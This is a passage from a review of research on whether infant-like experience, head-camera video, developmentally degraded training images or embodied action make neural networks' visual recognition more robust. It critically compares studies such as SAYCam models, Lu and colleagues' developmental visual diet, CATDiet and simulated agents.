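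Kasey Soska, Karen Adolph and Scott Johnson came closer to that question in *Systems in Development* (2010). They showed 28 babies, aged four and a half to seven and a half months, a solid wedge that swung a little from side to side, so that its back never came into view. Once the babies lost interest, they saw the complete wedge and a hollow shell that looked the same from the front, each turning all the way round. A baby who had assumed the wedge was solid should find the shell more surprising and look at it longer.

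Babies who could sit unaided, and who tended to turn objects over and pass them from hand to hand while looking at them, looked longer at the shell. Sitting seemed to help mainly because it freed the hands. Merely holding objects did not predict longer looking, so the link to turning them over is specific enough to be interesting. A vision system needs the ability tested here to recognise a chair from behind. But Soska and colleagues measured the babies' habits without changing them, and babies who handle objects skilfully at six months may be ahead in other ways, including eyesight.

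### Growing up with little movement

If crawling and handling objects were necessary for normal vision, people who could do neither as infants should have lasting deficits. Some evidence points to a delay. Anderson and colleagues describe seven babies with spina bifida, a spinal condition that often delays movement, who were tested every month on finding a toy hidden in one of two places. They succeeded on 14% of trials before they could crawl and 64% afterwards. Because they began crawling at different ages, from eight and a half to thirteen and a half months, the improvement is harder to attribute to age alone. But seven babies is a small sample, and growth of the nervous system might cause both crawling and better searching.

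Other studies found little lasting harm. In 2002, James Rivière and Roger Lécuyer tested young children with spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-weakening disease that had severely limited their movement. They did about as well as healthy children on a task that involved keeping track of where things were. In 2017, Ella Striem-Amit, Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza scanned the brains of five people born without hands. In most people, one part of the visual cortex responds to pictures of both hands and tools, presumably because people use tools with their hands. Four of the five had this overlap too.

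So crawling and hands may speed up development without being essential to it. However, these people could still move their eyes, others carried them about and brought them things, and the five adults without hands used tools with their feet. The studies also didn't test whether participants recognised objects in noisy pictures or from odd angles, so not crawling or not having hands could still make recognition less robust in the long term.

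### Chicks that had seen only one object

Researchers can control everything a chick sees, which they can't do with a baby, because chicks can walk and feed themselves soon after hatching. The psychologist Justin Wood raised newly hatched chicks in chambers where two of the walls were screens and there were no other objects to see. For the first week of his 2013 experiment, the screens showed a single computer-made object turning back and forth through 60 degrees. Chicks become attached to the first conspicuous moving thing they see and try to stay close to it, so in the second week Wood showed that object from new angles on one screen and a different object on the other, and recorded where each chick spent its time. The chicks generally preferred the object they had been raised with, even from angles they had never seen.

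A chick in this chamber could walk about, but the object was shown on a screen, so the chick could not see its back by walking round it or control how it turned. The chick learned to recognise the object from new angles without circling or handling it. It was not entirely passive, because it could still choose when to look and how close to stand.

The chicks did need to see an object's views in a continuous sequence. In later work, Wood and Samantha Wood showed the same kinds of view in scrambled order, and chicks raised this way failed to recognise the object across changes of view. This supports the idea that a learner can connect different views of a thing because they follow one another in time. The Woods also reported in 2021 that chicks raised with one object against one background could recognise it against new ones, so moving things to new backgrounds can't be the only way to learn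 to ignore a background. A chick may start with some ability to separate objects from what lies behind them.

In *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Lee, Gujarathi and Wood (2021) built a virtual copy of the chamber and trained networks on images from a simulated camera moving around inside it. The networks recognised the object from new angles about as well as the chicks did, and they didn't need more data. In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) found the same for vision transformers, which many researchers had thought needed especially large training sets. They trained the transformers to treat views close together in time as views of the same thing.

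This seems to conflict with the studies in which children needed far fewer pictures than networks, but the networks' task here was much easier. They had to tell a few simple objects apart in an almost empty world, whereas the children had to name everyday things from broken outlines. The networks also had help that no chick received, because the researchers scored them by training a simple classifier on their internal features with labelled pictures. Still, the networks did well just by watching. Simulated agents that had to act in the same virtual chamber mostly failed to recognise the object from new angles, so acting is not enough by itself.

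### Recording a childhood

Head cameras can give a network something like a child's own view. Such a recording resembles a yoked control. It preserves the effects of the child's actions, so if the child picks up a toy car and looks underneath, the recording shows the underside of the car. But the child chose where to look, and the network can't change the view.

The network also has less information than a riding kitten, because it receives no bodily signals of movement and usually no record of what the child did. But it makes no movements of its own, so it can't learn that such movements are useless, as the kitten might. If a network learns something from a recording, it can do so without control over its visual input, but if it fails, the lack of control is only one possible reason.

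In *Toddler-Inspired Visual Object Learning* (2018), Sven Bambach, David Crandall, Linda Smith and Chen Yu recorded toddlers and their parents playing together with 24 toys, all wearing head cameras and eye trackers. Neural networks trained on what the toddlers looked at recognised the toys better than networks trained on what the parents looked at during the same play. The toys filled more of the toddlers' view, and the toddlers saw them from more varied angles.

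Tsutsui, Crandall and Yu (2021), in *Reverse-engineer the Distributional Structure of Infant Egocentric Views*, found that toddlers' views were much more varied than their parents' for a toy car, which looks different from every side, but only slightly more varied for a SpongeBob doll, which doesn't. Both groups had many ordinary views of the car, but only the toddlers also had a cluster of views of its underside. Because the parents also handled the toys, the study compares two ways of handling them and doesn't test acting against watching.

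Tsutsui and colleagues then sorted the toddlers' pictures into similar and varied ones and trained networks on different mixtures. With 25 pictures of each toy, networks got about 52% right after training on varied pictures and 32% after training on similar ones. A mixture always did better than either alone. With 100 or more pictures per toy, a mixture of three-quarters similar and one-quarter varied pictures worked as well as the toddlers' original views. With 50 or fewer, the original views worked better than any mixture, so they had another advantage that the researchers could not identify.

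The mixture also helped with images that did not come from toddlers. Tsutsui and colleagues trained networks on ordinary web photographs of 12 categories, such as buses and horses, and tested them on plain computer-made pictures. The best mixture of similar and varied photographs did better than a random selection. The change from photographs to computer-made pictures is a distribution shift, so the result bears directly on robustness. It also suggests that engineers can reproduce at least some of the benefits of a toddler's data by choosing pictures from a static collection.

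### The same cup again and again

A baby's experience is also very repetitive. Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues (2025), in *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets*, mention a psychologist's son whose idea of a duck came mainly from a toy mallard, a soap dish and a Donald Duck sweet dispenser. To see whether this was typical, they counted how often individual cups, spoons, tables and other common objects appeared in head-camera recordings of 87 mealtimes from 14 babies aged 7 to 11 months.

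On average, one object accounted for 48% of a baby's views of its category, and the top three accounted for 78%, mainly because babies spend their days in a few places that contain the same few things. The pattern was much the same for tables and doors as for cups and spoons, so handling isn't needed to explain it. Views of a single object still varied a great deal. A cup might be upright, upside down, half hidden, or on the floor. The pictures of each category formed dense clusters of similar views with some links between clusters, a structure Ramirez and colleagues call "lumpy".

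To test whether uneven exposure to objects helps learning, researchers trained three kinds of network on small image sets of equal size. Some sets contained many varied views of a few objects and fewer views of the rest, while others showed every object about equally often. The researchers then tested the networks on new members of each category, such as dogs the networks had never seen. Networks trained on the uneven sets did slightly better in every comparison, although engineers would normally expect the even sets to work better. One set of tests used animal faces, and another used computer models of objects such as chairs and bottles.

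The advantage was small, and Ramirez and colleagues say they can't yet tell whether it came from the uneven frequencies, the varied views, or another factor that accompanies them. They also used labels throughout, while a baby hears names only now and then. Still, the finding makes a baby's narrow experience look like less of a handicap. The researchers assembled the lumpy sets themselves from existing pictures, so the finding is no evidence that acting itself helps a learner.

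### Networks that grew up on SAYCam

The best-known collection of head-camera video is SAYCam, in which three children wore a camera for about two hours a week from the age of 6 months to 32 months. Its 470 to 480 hours of video cover only a small part of the time the children were awake. Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake trained networks on about 200 hours from one child, without labels. In 2024, they reported that the best networks reached, on average, about 70% of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet. Results for the other two children were very similar. A network can therefore learn a good deal about objects from a few hundred hours of one child's video, though much less than from a million chosen photographs.

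In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang, Orhan and Lake (2024) trained a network to match frames from 61 hours of one child's video with the speech heard at the time. They then tested whether it could pick the picture that matched a word from a set of four, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. It chose correctly about 62% of the time with frames from the child's own recordings, and about 35% of the time with pictures of single objects on a white background. The network had learned some words, but it was much less accurate when the pictures looked different, a weakness it shares with static image classifiers.

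One child might be unusual, so Vong and Lake (2025) repeated the work with all three in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*. Speech recognition software gave them about seven times as much transcribed material. Networks trained on each child's recordings learned to match words to things, and changing the network's design made only a modest difference. "Robustness" in the title means that the finding holds across these children and designs. Most of the test pictures came from the same child's recordings, so we can't tell from these scores whether a network would recognise a ball in somebody else's house.

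In *BabyVLM-V2*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a more capable model from scratch on SAYCam to answer questions about pictures and videos. They tested it on ten tasks adapted from a standard set of tests for young children. On some tasks, including ones about number, it did better than GPT-4o, a much larger model that OpenAI released in 2024.

Two features of the training make the comparison with GPT-4o less impressive. Wang and colleagues gave their model extra practice on examples of most of the test tasks, drawn from the same kind of video. They also used CLIP, a network trained on web data, to select the frames that matched what people were saying, so the model learned from footage that had already been filtered. Their test suite also includes a separate set of pictures from adults' head cameras, and scores on that set are a better guide to robustness than the comparison with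 GPT-4o.

### Does the order of a baby's video matter?

A three-month-old mostly sees whatever is visible from a cot or a parent's shoulder, and the scene changes slowly. By ten months, the baby is crawling, and the view is busier and changes faster. In *Curriculum Learning with Infant Egocentric Videos* (2023), Saber Sheybani and colleagues used this difference to test staged training. They divided head-camera video from babies' first year into three age groups and trained networks on it without labels. Some networks received the groups from youngest to oldest, some in reverse, and some mixed.

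Networks that started with the youngest babies' video did best on later tests. This comparison fits the bottom row of the table of four learners, since all the networks learned from babies they could not influence and only the order of the video differed. It is some of the most direct evidence that a natural order of experience can help a machine. Unlike schedules that artificially blur or grey the pictures, this training order uses changes that came from the babies' own growth.

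Sheybani and colleagues traced the benefit of starting with the youngest babies' video to its being slow and simple. Slow, simple video from a source other than babies might therefore work just as well. The study mainly measured how well the networks performed on new tasks after training. A network could improve on this measure without coping better with noise or unusual backgrounds, so the effect on robustness is still unknown.

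### Where watching has failed so far

Babies expect hidden objects to keep existing before they turn one, so a network trained on a baby's view might learn this too. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained a model, V-JEPA, on SAYCam. V-JEPA learns by predicting its own internal features for hidden parts of a video, rather than every pixel. They tested it on pairs of clips, one showing a possible event and the other an impossible one, such as an object vanishing. The model passes if its predictions are further off, on average, for the impossible clip.

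| Model | Trained on | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | SAYCam, 472 hours | 50% |
| VideoMAE, another video model | SAYCam | 53% |
| V-JEPA | Online tutorials, 128 hours | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Mostly web video, over 1.7 million hours | 52% |
| People | | 96% |

Guessing would give 50%. Su and colleagues conclude that neither more video nor more childlike video is likely to be enough, and suggest that children may learn physics by relating what they see to their own movements. On that view, SAYCam falls short because it doesn't record the child's actions.

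The models did fail, but this experiment can't show why. Every model scored close to chance, including one trained on more than 3,600 times as much video as SAYCam contains, so the test could hardly have shown whether a baby's view was better or worse than any other. Su and colleagues also found that a model's errors rose and fell in almost the same way during possible and impossible clips, which makes an average over the whole clip very sensitive to noise. SAYCam may also contain too few clear examples of such events, since the model that Zhang and colleagues trained on purpose-made animations learned them by watching alone.

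A fairer test of the role of action would train two copies of a model on the same video and give only one of them data on the child's movements. BabyView, a newer and larger collection of the same kind as SAYCam, allows a partial version of this test because motion sensors in the camera recorded the child's head movements, though not hand movements. If the copy with the movement data did better, that would show that information about movement helps. Testing whether choosing the movements also helps would require a learner that can move.

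## Networks trained on images that mature as an infant's vision does

A camera on a baby's head records a sharper and more colourful scene than the baby sees. Newborns have an acuity of about 20/600, which means they must be within 20 feet of something to see detail that an adult with normal sight can see from 600 feet. They also see little colour and miss faint differences between light and dark. Their vision is presumably poor because their eyes and brains are unfinished. Some researchers think this poor start is also useful, because a learner that can't see fine detail has to learn large shapes first.

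Researchers have tested whether staged training helps by training networks on pictures that start blurred and grey and gradually become clear. These networks have no body and don't choose their pictures, so any benefit would be evidence for training in stages, not for acting in the world, provided that networks trained on the same pictures in shuffled order do worse.

### Children who gained their sight late

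The idea came largely from studies of children born with cataracts, which cloud the lens of the eye. In 2001, Richard Le Grand, Daphne Maurer and colleagues tested people who had been treated for cataracts in both eyes when they were two to six months old. Years later, they could tell two faces apart when the eyes or mouths had different shapes, but had trouble when only the distances between the features differed. Noticing those distances requires taking in much of the face at once.

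Lukas Vogelsang, Pawan Sinha and colleagues offered an explanation in 2018. They suggested that the eye goes on maturing behind a cataract, so a child whose sight begins late starts with sharper vision than a newborn and can rely on small details. To test this, they trained networks to recognise faces. Networks trained first on blurred faces and then on sharp ones developed filters that covered larger areas. They also recognised faces better across different amounts of blur than networks trained only on sharp faces.

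In 2024, Marin Vogelsang, Sinha and colleagues reported a similar result for colour in ten children who had been blind from birth and gained their sight through surgery. These children recognised far fewer pictures when the colour was removed, while children with normal sight did about as well as before. Most babies have weak colour vision at first and must learn to recognise things by light and dark. The late-sighted children began with more mature colour vision and apparently came to depend on it.

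Whatever the sharpness or colour of their first sights, these children missed months or years of seeing, and many still see poorly after surgery, so the lost time alone could explain their difficulties. Maurer and colleagues also found in 1999 that babies treated in their first nine months had only a newborn's acuity when they first saw, although it began to improve within an hour. Because babies treated that early did start with blurred vision, Vogelsang's explanation suits children treated years later better than the people in Le Grand's study. With a network, researchers can change the quality of the early images and keep everything else the same.

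### A simulated childhood of 25 years

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed simulation of this kind in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*. They collected measurements of how well people see fine detail, colour and faint contrast from birth to age 25, and fitted a curve for each ability. During training, a program degrades each picture to match eyesight at a simulated age, which rises with every pass through the training pictures.

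The amount of blur depends on acuity. Their formula simplifies to

blur = picture width / (750 × acuity)

where blur is the spread of the smoothing filter in pixels, and acuity is a fraction such as 20/600. A picture 224 pixels wide gets about 9 pixels of blur for a newborn, 1.5 for a child with 20/100 vision, and 0.3 for an adult. For colour, the program mixes each picture with a grey copy of itself. If colour sensitivity at some age is 30% of an adult's, the result is 30% original and 70% grey.

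Contrast is more complicated. Any picture can be split into waves of light and dark, with broad waves for large shapes and narrow ones for fine detail. The program measures the power of each wave and deletes those that fall below a cut-off:

cut-off = starting fraction × power of the strongest wave × (1 − contrast sensitivity)

Sensitivity runs from 0 to 1. If the starting fraction is 1/10,000 and sensitivity is zero, the picture loses every wave with less than 1/10,000 of the strongest wave's power. At half of adult sensitivity, the cut-off falls to 1/20,000. (The full formula also has a divisor that can lower the cut-off further in later childhood.)

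The researchers also had to decide how fast the network's simulated age should increase over the 300 passes of training. At one month per pass, the 25 years take up all of training, while at four months per pass, the network reaches adult vision after 75 passes and keeps it for the rest.

### More shape, sometimes at a cost

The main tests used ResNet-50 and ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million pictures in 565 everyday categories. With standard training, the network had a shape bias of 0.34 and named 62.99% of ordinary test pictures correctly. When each pass through the training pictures simulated four months of an infant's visual development, shape bias rose to 0.70 and accuracy to 65.03%. At two months per pass, shape bias reached 0.83, but accuracy fell by about 4.3 points. The slowest schedule, one month per pass, gave a shape bias of 0.90, which is within the human range. The three versions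 differed in their contrast settings as well as their speed.

*Getting into Shape*, an earlier conference report by the same team (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025), gave the standard network a shape bias of 45% instead of 34%, while its figures for the simulated childhoods were close to the later ones. The size of the improvement is therefore a little uncertain, but it is large either way.

Each of the main scores comes from a single trained network. Lu and colleagues also picked their three versions by comparing shape bias and accuracy across 48 combinations of settings on a smaller image collection, which could favour lucky results. But shape bias also rose when they used the same settings on larger collections without further adjustment. It rose in eight other network designs and in networks that learned without labels as well.

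Shape bias leaves out a network's misses, so a second test is more informative. It uses scenes arranged to form a larger shape, such as a medieval village laid out like a teapot. The standard network named the shape in 8.7% of these pictures, and the network whose training images matured most slowly named it in 36.2%. A network trained on pictures repainted in artistic styles scored 14.3%, despite its high shape bias on the usual test. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much larger commercial model that is now well out of date, scored 21.2%. Training on maturing images clearly helped, but the best network trained this way still named neither the shape nor the scene in about 44% of the pictures.

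Earlier researchers had mostly credited blur, so Lu and colleagues trained networks in which only some abilities matured. Shape bias was 0.85 when contrast, acuity and colour all matured, 0.73 with contrast alone, 0.44 with acuity and colour, and 0.41 with acuity alone. They explain that strong, broad waves carry an object's overall structure, while weak ones carry mostly texture.

That may be right, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. Fine detail in photographs usually consists of weak waves, so deleting weak waves also removes much of the detail. Contrast sensitivity also matures more slowly than acuity, so the contrast-only network trained on degraded pictures for longer. The researchers trained only one network for each combination. A fairer comparison would apply blur and contrast reduction for the same number of passes and remove about the same amount of detail with each.

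The most important comparison for staged training is with the shuffled control, in which networks saw the same levels of blur, contrast and colour in random order. After the first 20 simulated months, the networks that matured in the normal order had a consistently higher shape bias than the shuffled ones, averaged over three networks of each kind. This is good evidence that order affects shape bias. The researchers did not report the same comparison for noise, bad weather or attacks, so the study doesn't show whether order matters for those.

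### Noise, rain and very small attacks

Averaged over three training runs, the network with two months per pass was about twice as accurate as the standard network on pictures with severe noise, blur or weather effects. It was three to four times as accurate on pictures with severe compression or similar loss of quality. The gain is specific to corruption robustness, since the network was slightly less accurate than the standard one on clean pictures.

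Some of the gains may have come from familiarity with the damage. The training included the same kind of blur as the tests. It also deleted each picture's weak waves, roughly as JPEG compression does, which might help to explain the large gain on JPEG-compressed images. But the training included no added noise, rain or snow, so familiarity can't explain all the gains.

The results against deliberate attacks are much weaker than they first appear. Under the strongest version of a standard attack, which follows the network's gradient in repeated small steps, accuracy rose from 11% with standard training to 39%. But this attack could change each colour value by only 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, about one-sixteenth of the limit in a common test. An ordinary image file stores colour values in increments of 1/255, about four times the largest change allowed, so saving the attacked image would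 usually undo the attack. The study's "black-box attacks" were random noise, not designed to fool the network.

The simulated childhood changes only the training pictures, so the finished network has none of the special defences that scramble gradients, which adaptive attacks often defeat. The improvement is probably real for tiny changes, but the tests can't show whether it would survive an attack of normal size. Lu and colleagues also compared their method with adversarial training, which did well against gradient attacks. Their method did better against random noise and most ordinary damage, and took less than a quarter of the computing time.

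ap Verlag's *Kleine KI-Modelle sehen robuster* says the study was the cover story of Nature Machine Intelligence and mentions improvements in robustness of up to five times. Such ratios can make a network seem better than it is when the standard network's accuracy is very low. A network with 39% accuracy is three and a half times as accurate as one with 11%, but it is still wrong most of the time.

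### From grey to colour in thirty passes

In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025) simulated a much shorter childhood and added the continuity over time of normal vision. Their method, CATDiet, is named for colour, acuity and time. They trained networks without labels on videos that each circle a single object, such as a cup or a bicycle, using ten frames per video, about 36 degrees apart.

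Colour increases in five stages over 30 passes. In the first, each picture keeps between 20% and 36% of its colour, and in the last, between 84% and 100%. Over the same period, blur falls from 4 pixels to 3, 2, 1 and then none. By Lu and colleagues' formula, 4 pixels of blur corresponds to about 20/270 vision, so even the first stage is sharper than a newborn's sight. The early stages last longer than most of the later ones because babies' eyesight improves fastest at first. Throughout training, the network also learns to give neighbouring frames similar internal descriptions, so that it treats different views of a cup as the same cup.

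The researchers then trained a simple classifier on each network's features and tested it on damaged pictures. For colour alone, they compared the normal order with four alternatives. The alternative that kept the first stage's faded colours throughout did worse than the normal order. The table gives the mean corruption errors (lower is better) for the other three.

| Training pictures | Mean corruption error |
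|---|---|
| Full colour throughout | 90.8 |
| Colour to grey | 94.1 |
| The same colour levels, shuffled | 87.3 |
| Grey to colour | 84.8 |

Training that moved from grey to colour images lowered the error by 6 points compared with training in full colour. Training in shuffled order lowered it by 3.5 points, so more than half of the benefit came from using faded images in any order, and the grey-to-colour order added the other 2.5 points.

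When Cai and colleagues combined colour, blur and continuity, the error dropped to 72.0, compared with 84.8 or more for each one alone. Accuracy on clean pictures rose to 72.9%, compared with 68.5% for colour alone and 55.8% for blur alone. The combination also widened the gap between the normal order and the shuffled one. For one of the two learning methods, however, they also changed the temperature as the stages advanced. This setting controls how strongly training focuses on separating pictures that the network easily confuses. The other method kept the temperature fixed and still did better in the normal order, so the temperature change can't be the whole explanation.

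The benefit of continuity depended on having real views. In a related test with a longer training schedule, accuracy was 83.0% with neighbouring frames and 82.4% when every other frame was replaced with an artificially warped picture, but it fell to 70.6% when all the pairs were built from warped copies of single frames. Warping can apparently approximate the view from a small step to the side, but it can't show the back of an object. Someone else had already filmed the object from all sides, so the network did not have to move around it.

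Cai and colleagues also compare their network with babies on the visual cliff. They showed it three computer-generated scenes from a crawling baby's viewpoint and asked which of two markers was nearer. The staged network was right all three times, while the shuffled one made mistakes. This is a very small test, since guessing would get all three right one time in eight. Judging depth is also only part of what babies learn, since they can see a drop well before they become wary of it.

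### A short childhood before ordinary training

Cai and colleagues also tested a more practical version, CombDiet, which uses the infant-like stages for the first 30% of training and standard training for the rest, still matching neighbouring frames. They trained four kinds of network on about 35,000 frames from one child's head camera. The table shows the average of the four networks' mean corruption errors.

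| Training | Damaged frames from the child's camera | Damaged ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Stages in order, then standard | 78.1 | 68.3 |
| Stages shuffled, then standard | 88.3 | 80.1 |
| Standard throughout | 86.0 | 74.0 |

The staged networks made fewer errors on both sets. They outperformed standard training by 6 to 8 points. But standard training also lacked the matching of neighbouring frames, so the order of training may not explain the whole gain.

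The shuffled version should settle this, but it has problems. The researchers mention only standard training in its second phase, so it is unclear whether these networks kept matching neighbouring frames. The shuffled networks also did worse than those with standard training, whereas in the colour experiment shuffling had still helped. When the researchers repeated the experiment with videos of 50 kinds of object, the shuffled version of one network design recognised only 16.8% of clean pictures, while the other two versions recognised about 80%. That network had evidently failed to learn properly, and a control that sometimes fails this way makes the normal order look better than it is.

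Some other results favoured standard training. On black silhouettes from three categories, where guessing would be right a third of the time, one staged network scored 41% and its standard counterpart 54%. With the 50 kinds of object, another staged network was about 5 points less accurate on clean pictures and hardly better on damaged ones. The length of the staged period made little difference. In one test, accuracy was 74.4% when the stages took up 30% of training and 73.1% when they took up 70%.

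### When colour gives the wrong answer

Training a network on grey images first could also protect it from shortcuts based on colour. Suppose that most of the 3s in a collection of handwritten digits are red and most of the 7s are green. A network trained in full colour from the start can sort most of them by colour alone, whereas one that starts with grey images has to use shape, and may keep doing so when colour is added.

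Cheon and Paik (2025), in *Training with degraded data for debiased representation in neural networks*, trained networks on pictures that were grey and blurred at first and gradually gained colour and detail. They used coloured digits and small photographs in which the type of damage, such as noise, predicted the category. The networks did about as well as conventionally trained ones on test pictures that kept the misleading cue, and significantly better on pictures where the cue pointed to the wrong answer.

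In this respect the networks resemble the late-sighted children, who seem to have relied on colour because it was available from the start. But the result comes from a short conference abstract with no figures and no mention of a shuffled control. The method is also limited to shortcuts that greying or blurring removes. It might stop a network from using the green of a meadow to identify cows, but a metal token on an X-ray may be just as visible in grey. A network trained only on grey pictures would also avoid the colour shortcut, but it couldn't use colour where colour is useful.

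### When a poor start does harm

Starting with blurred pictures can also do a network lasting harm. In *Critical learning periods in deep networks* (2018), Alessandro Achille, Matteo Rovere and Stefano Soatto trained networks on blurred pictures and then on sharp ones. The longer the networks trained on blurred pictures, the worse they did in the end, even after many further passes through sharp ones. The researchers compared this to critical periods in animals. For instance, a kitten with one eye covered for its first months may never see normally with that eye.

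Gal Katzhendler and Daphna Weinshall also disputed the benefits of early blur in a 2019 letter responding to Vogelsang's study of faces, *Potential upside of high initial visual acuity?* Their main concern was that a network trained first on blurred images might settle on a poor solution and be unable to leave it once the images became sharp. They titled a related paper *Blurred images lead to bad local minima*.

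A network may learn little from degraded input. In *Simulating Infant Senses with Age-Tuned Networks*, Mohapatra (2026) trained small networks behind filters that matched a baby's senses at each age. At the newborn stage, the position of a toy could not be recovered from the network's features (R² of 0.00, where 1 is perfect recovery). A different network trained directly to find the toy in the same blurred input reached 0.57, so the input contained information about the toy's position that the first network had not learned. A critical period also appeared in these simulations, although it was not built in.

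Raj and Gandhi (2025), in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, suggest that early blur can both harm and help a network. It usually lowers accuracy on clean pictures, which is what Achille and colleagues had measured, but the benefit appears on damaged pictures. Raj and Gandhi trained networks with strong blur and then weaker blur for the first 20% of training, then with mostly sharp pictures.

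On CIFAR-10, the blurred start cut an ordinary ResNet-18's error rate on damaged pictures from 25.0% to 18.8% but raised it on clean ones from 5.2% to 6.9%. On 100 of ImageNet's categories, errors on damaged pictures fell from 53.7% to 49.2%, while errors on clean ones rose from 13.1% to 15.2%. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on the pictures the network will be used on. The benefit was much smaller for a newer design called ConvNeXt, whose error rate on damaged pictures fell from 17.0% to 16.4%. The blurred start also made networks worse at handling changes in brightness and contrast.

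The blurred start gave little protection from attacks of a more normal size. When an attacker could change each colour value by up to 2 steps out of 255, the attack succeeded 50.4% of the time, compared with 54.3% for standard training. Adversarial training reduced this to 21.0%, and adding the blurred start didn't improve on that. The pictures and networks differ from those of Lu and colleagues, but the result is another reason to doubt that simulating infant visual development protects against serious attacks.

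Cai and colleagues measured how sensitive a network's outputs were to small changes in its connections during training. In their staged network, this sensitivity rose until about the fifth pass and then fell, while in the shuffled one it only fell. They compare this pattern to the rise and fall in the number of connections between cells in a young monkey's visual cortex. But Achille and colleagues had already found a similar pattern in networks trained normally, and had linked it to the period when blur does the most harm. The pattern may therefore be common in learning, which makes it weak evidence that a network is developing like an animal.

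### Is it the order or only the blur?

Raj and Gandhi also trained a network without stages, with 20% of the pictures blurred and the rest sharp throughout. The table compares it with their staged network on CIFAR-10, using plain error rates.

| Training | Errors on clean pictures | Errors on damaged pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp pictures only | 5.43% | 24.60% |
| 20% blurred pictures, no stages | 6.18% | 18.02% |
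| Blurred to sharp | 6.63% | 17.58% |

The mixture without stages reduced errors on damaged pictures by 6.6 points, and the staged schedule by 7.0. Training without stages therefore gave about 94% of the benefit. Raj and Gandhi take the remaining 0.4 points as evidence for starting with blur, but the staged network also saw more blurred pictures overall. Its schedule kept mixing them in until the end to prevent forgetting, and about 36% of its training pictures were blurred, nearly twice as many as in the mixture. The extra blur alone might explain the small difference.

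Their reversed schedule has the same problem on a larger scale. It did very badly, with errors on 36.0% of damaged pictures. But it had only 13 passes of sharp pictures before 187 passes of mostly blurred ones, so it changed the mix of pictures as well as their order. Another version, with 20 passes of blurred pictures followed by 180 of sharp ones and no mixing, made errors on 20.2% of clean pictures. Raj and Gandhi attribute this to forgetting. That is hard to believe, because a network that forgets its blurred pictures should still do well on the sharp ones it has just seen. The result may reflect a fault in that training run.

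Other work also suggests that a blurred start is not enough. In 2021, Hojin Jang and Frank Tong trained networks on images of faces or objects that gradually became clearer. Networks trained on faces continued to cope well with blur, as Vogelsang and colleagues had found, but those trained on objects lost this ability as the images became sharp. The overall arrangement of a face, which blur leaves intact, helps to identify it, whereas objects can often be identified by small details. Once those details became visible, the networks shifted to using them. Jang and Tong concluded that blurry vision in infancy can't by itself explain why adults recognise blurred objects.

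In 2023, Sou Yoshihara, Taiki Fukiage and Shin'ya Nishida found that mixing blurred and sharp pictures throughout training made networks cope with blur much more as people do. But it only slightly reduced the networks' preference for texture and left them far from a human shape bias. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that blur alone does little for shape bias. It also shows that a network can become good at handling blur without becoming much better at using an object's overall arrangement.

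These mixtures are perhaps closer to a person's real experience than training in which the blur stops after an early phase. Adults still see blurred things all the time, at the edge of vision, in fog, or when they are looking at something nearer or further away. If this lifelong mixture keeps people robust to blur, the poor eyesight of infancy may contribute little to that robustness.

The evidence for ordering the lessons themselves is even weaker. In *Developmental Pretraining (DPT) for Image Classification Networks*, Rajesh and Gupta (2023) taught a network first to find edges, then to recognise simple shapes such as triangles and stars, and finally to recognise objects in photographs. They hoped it would learn the objects faster than a network with no earlier training, but the early lessons seemed to hinder it. They did not test robustness. They suspect that the network had learned the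 artificial shapes too narrowly. Either a poor choice of lessons or a flaw in the general idea could explain the failure.

A larger test comes from language models rather than vision. The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, invites researchers to train models on no more than 100 million words, roughly as many as a child might encounter. The organisers reported that arranging the text from simple to difficult was one of the most popular approaches in the first round, but mostly brought little or no improvement. Wu and colleagues had found much the same when they ordered photographs by difficulty.

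Changing image quality during training may work better than ordering images by difficulty because it changes which features a network can use. Easy photographs still contain texture, while heavily degraded ones contain very little. That would explain why Lu and colleagues found that order affected shape bias, when ordering by difficulty usually had no effect. Most of the gain in robustness to image damage, though, seems to come from training on degraded images, whatever their order. A better comparison would train the staged and shuffled networks on exactly the same degraded images, check that the shuffled network had learned properly, and run both through the full range of robustness tests.

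Those tests should include unusual viewpoints and backgrounds, which are missing from the main robustness results here. Cai and colleagues trained networks on a child's video and tested them on ImageNet pictures, but they trained a new classifier on ImageNet before testing, so the test pictures came from the same source as the classifier's training pictures. Staged training might make a network rely more on a chair's outline, but it can't teach the network what the chair looks like from behind unless the training pictures include that view.

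## Agents that act compared with networks that only watch

An agent that can move can go and look at the back of a chair instead of waiting for a picture of it. Researchers have built such agents, mostly in simulated rooms, and compared what they learned with what networks learned from pictures alone. Good evidence that acting makes vision robust would need a yoked control, equal amounts of data for both learners, and a test on changed pictures. None of the experiments below has all three, so most of their results have more than one explanation.

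### Walking up to a red ball

Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, found that an agent did much better than a classifier that saw still pictures. Both learners faced two objects in a small simulated room and received an instruction such as "find a red ball". The agent earned a reward for walking up to the right object and bumping into it. The classifier saw only the opening view and answered "left" or "right". The two networks were identical except for the last layer. Some combinations of colour and shape never appeared in training, so a learner might meet red boxes and blue balls but no red balls. On these missing combinations, the agent chose correctly every time and the classifier 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

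The agent saw many views for each instruction, while the classifier saw only one. Hill and colleagues compare the agent's richer experience to data augmentation. During the test, the agent could also look at the objects up close before acting. The classifier was only 95% accurate even on combinations it had trained on, perhaps because the objects were too far away to tell apart. A fairer control would train the classifier on every frame of the agent's walks and test both on the same views.

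In another of their experiments, all the agents acted, but their views differed. The agents learned to pick up ten objects and to put three of them on a bed. They were then tested on putting the other seven there. Agents that saw their world from above, as a fixed grid, succeeded 40% of the time. When the view of the grid moved with the agent, success rose to 60%, almost the same as in a three-dimensional room (63%). The agents in both grids had the same actions available, so the improvement came from the view. The view in a head-camera recording also moves with the body, so a network trained on such recordings might get this benefit without acting.

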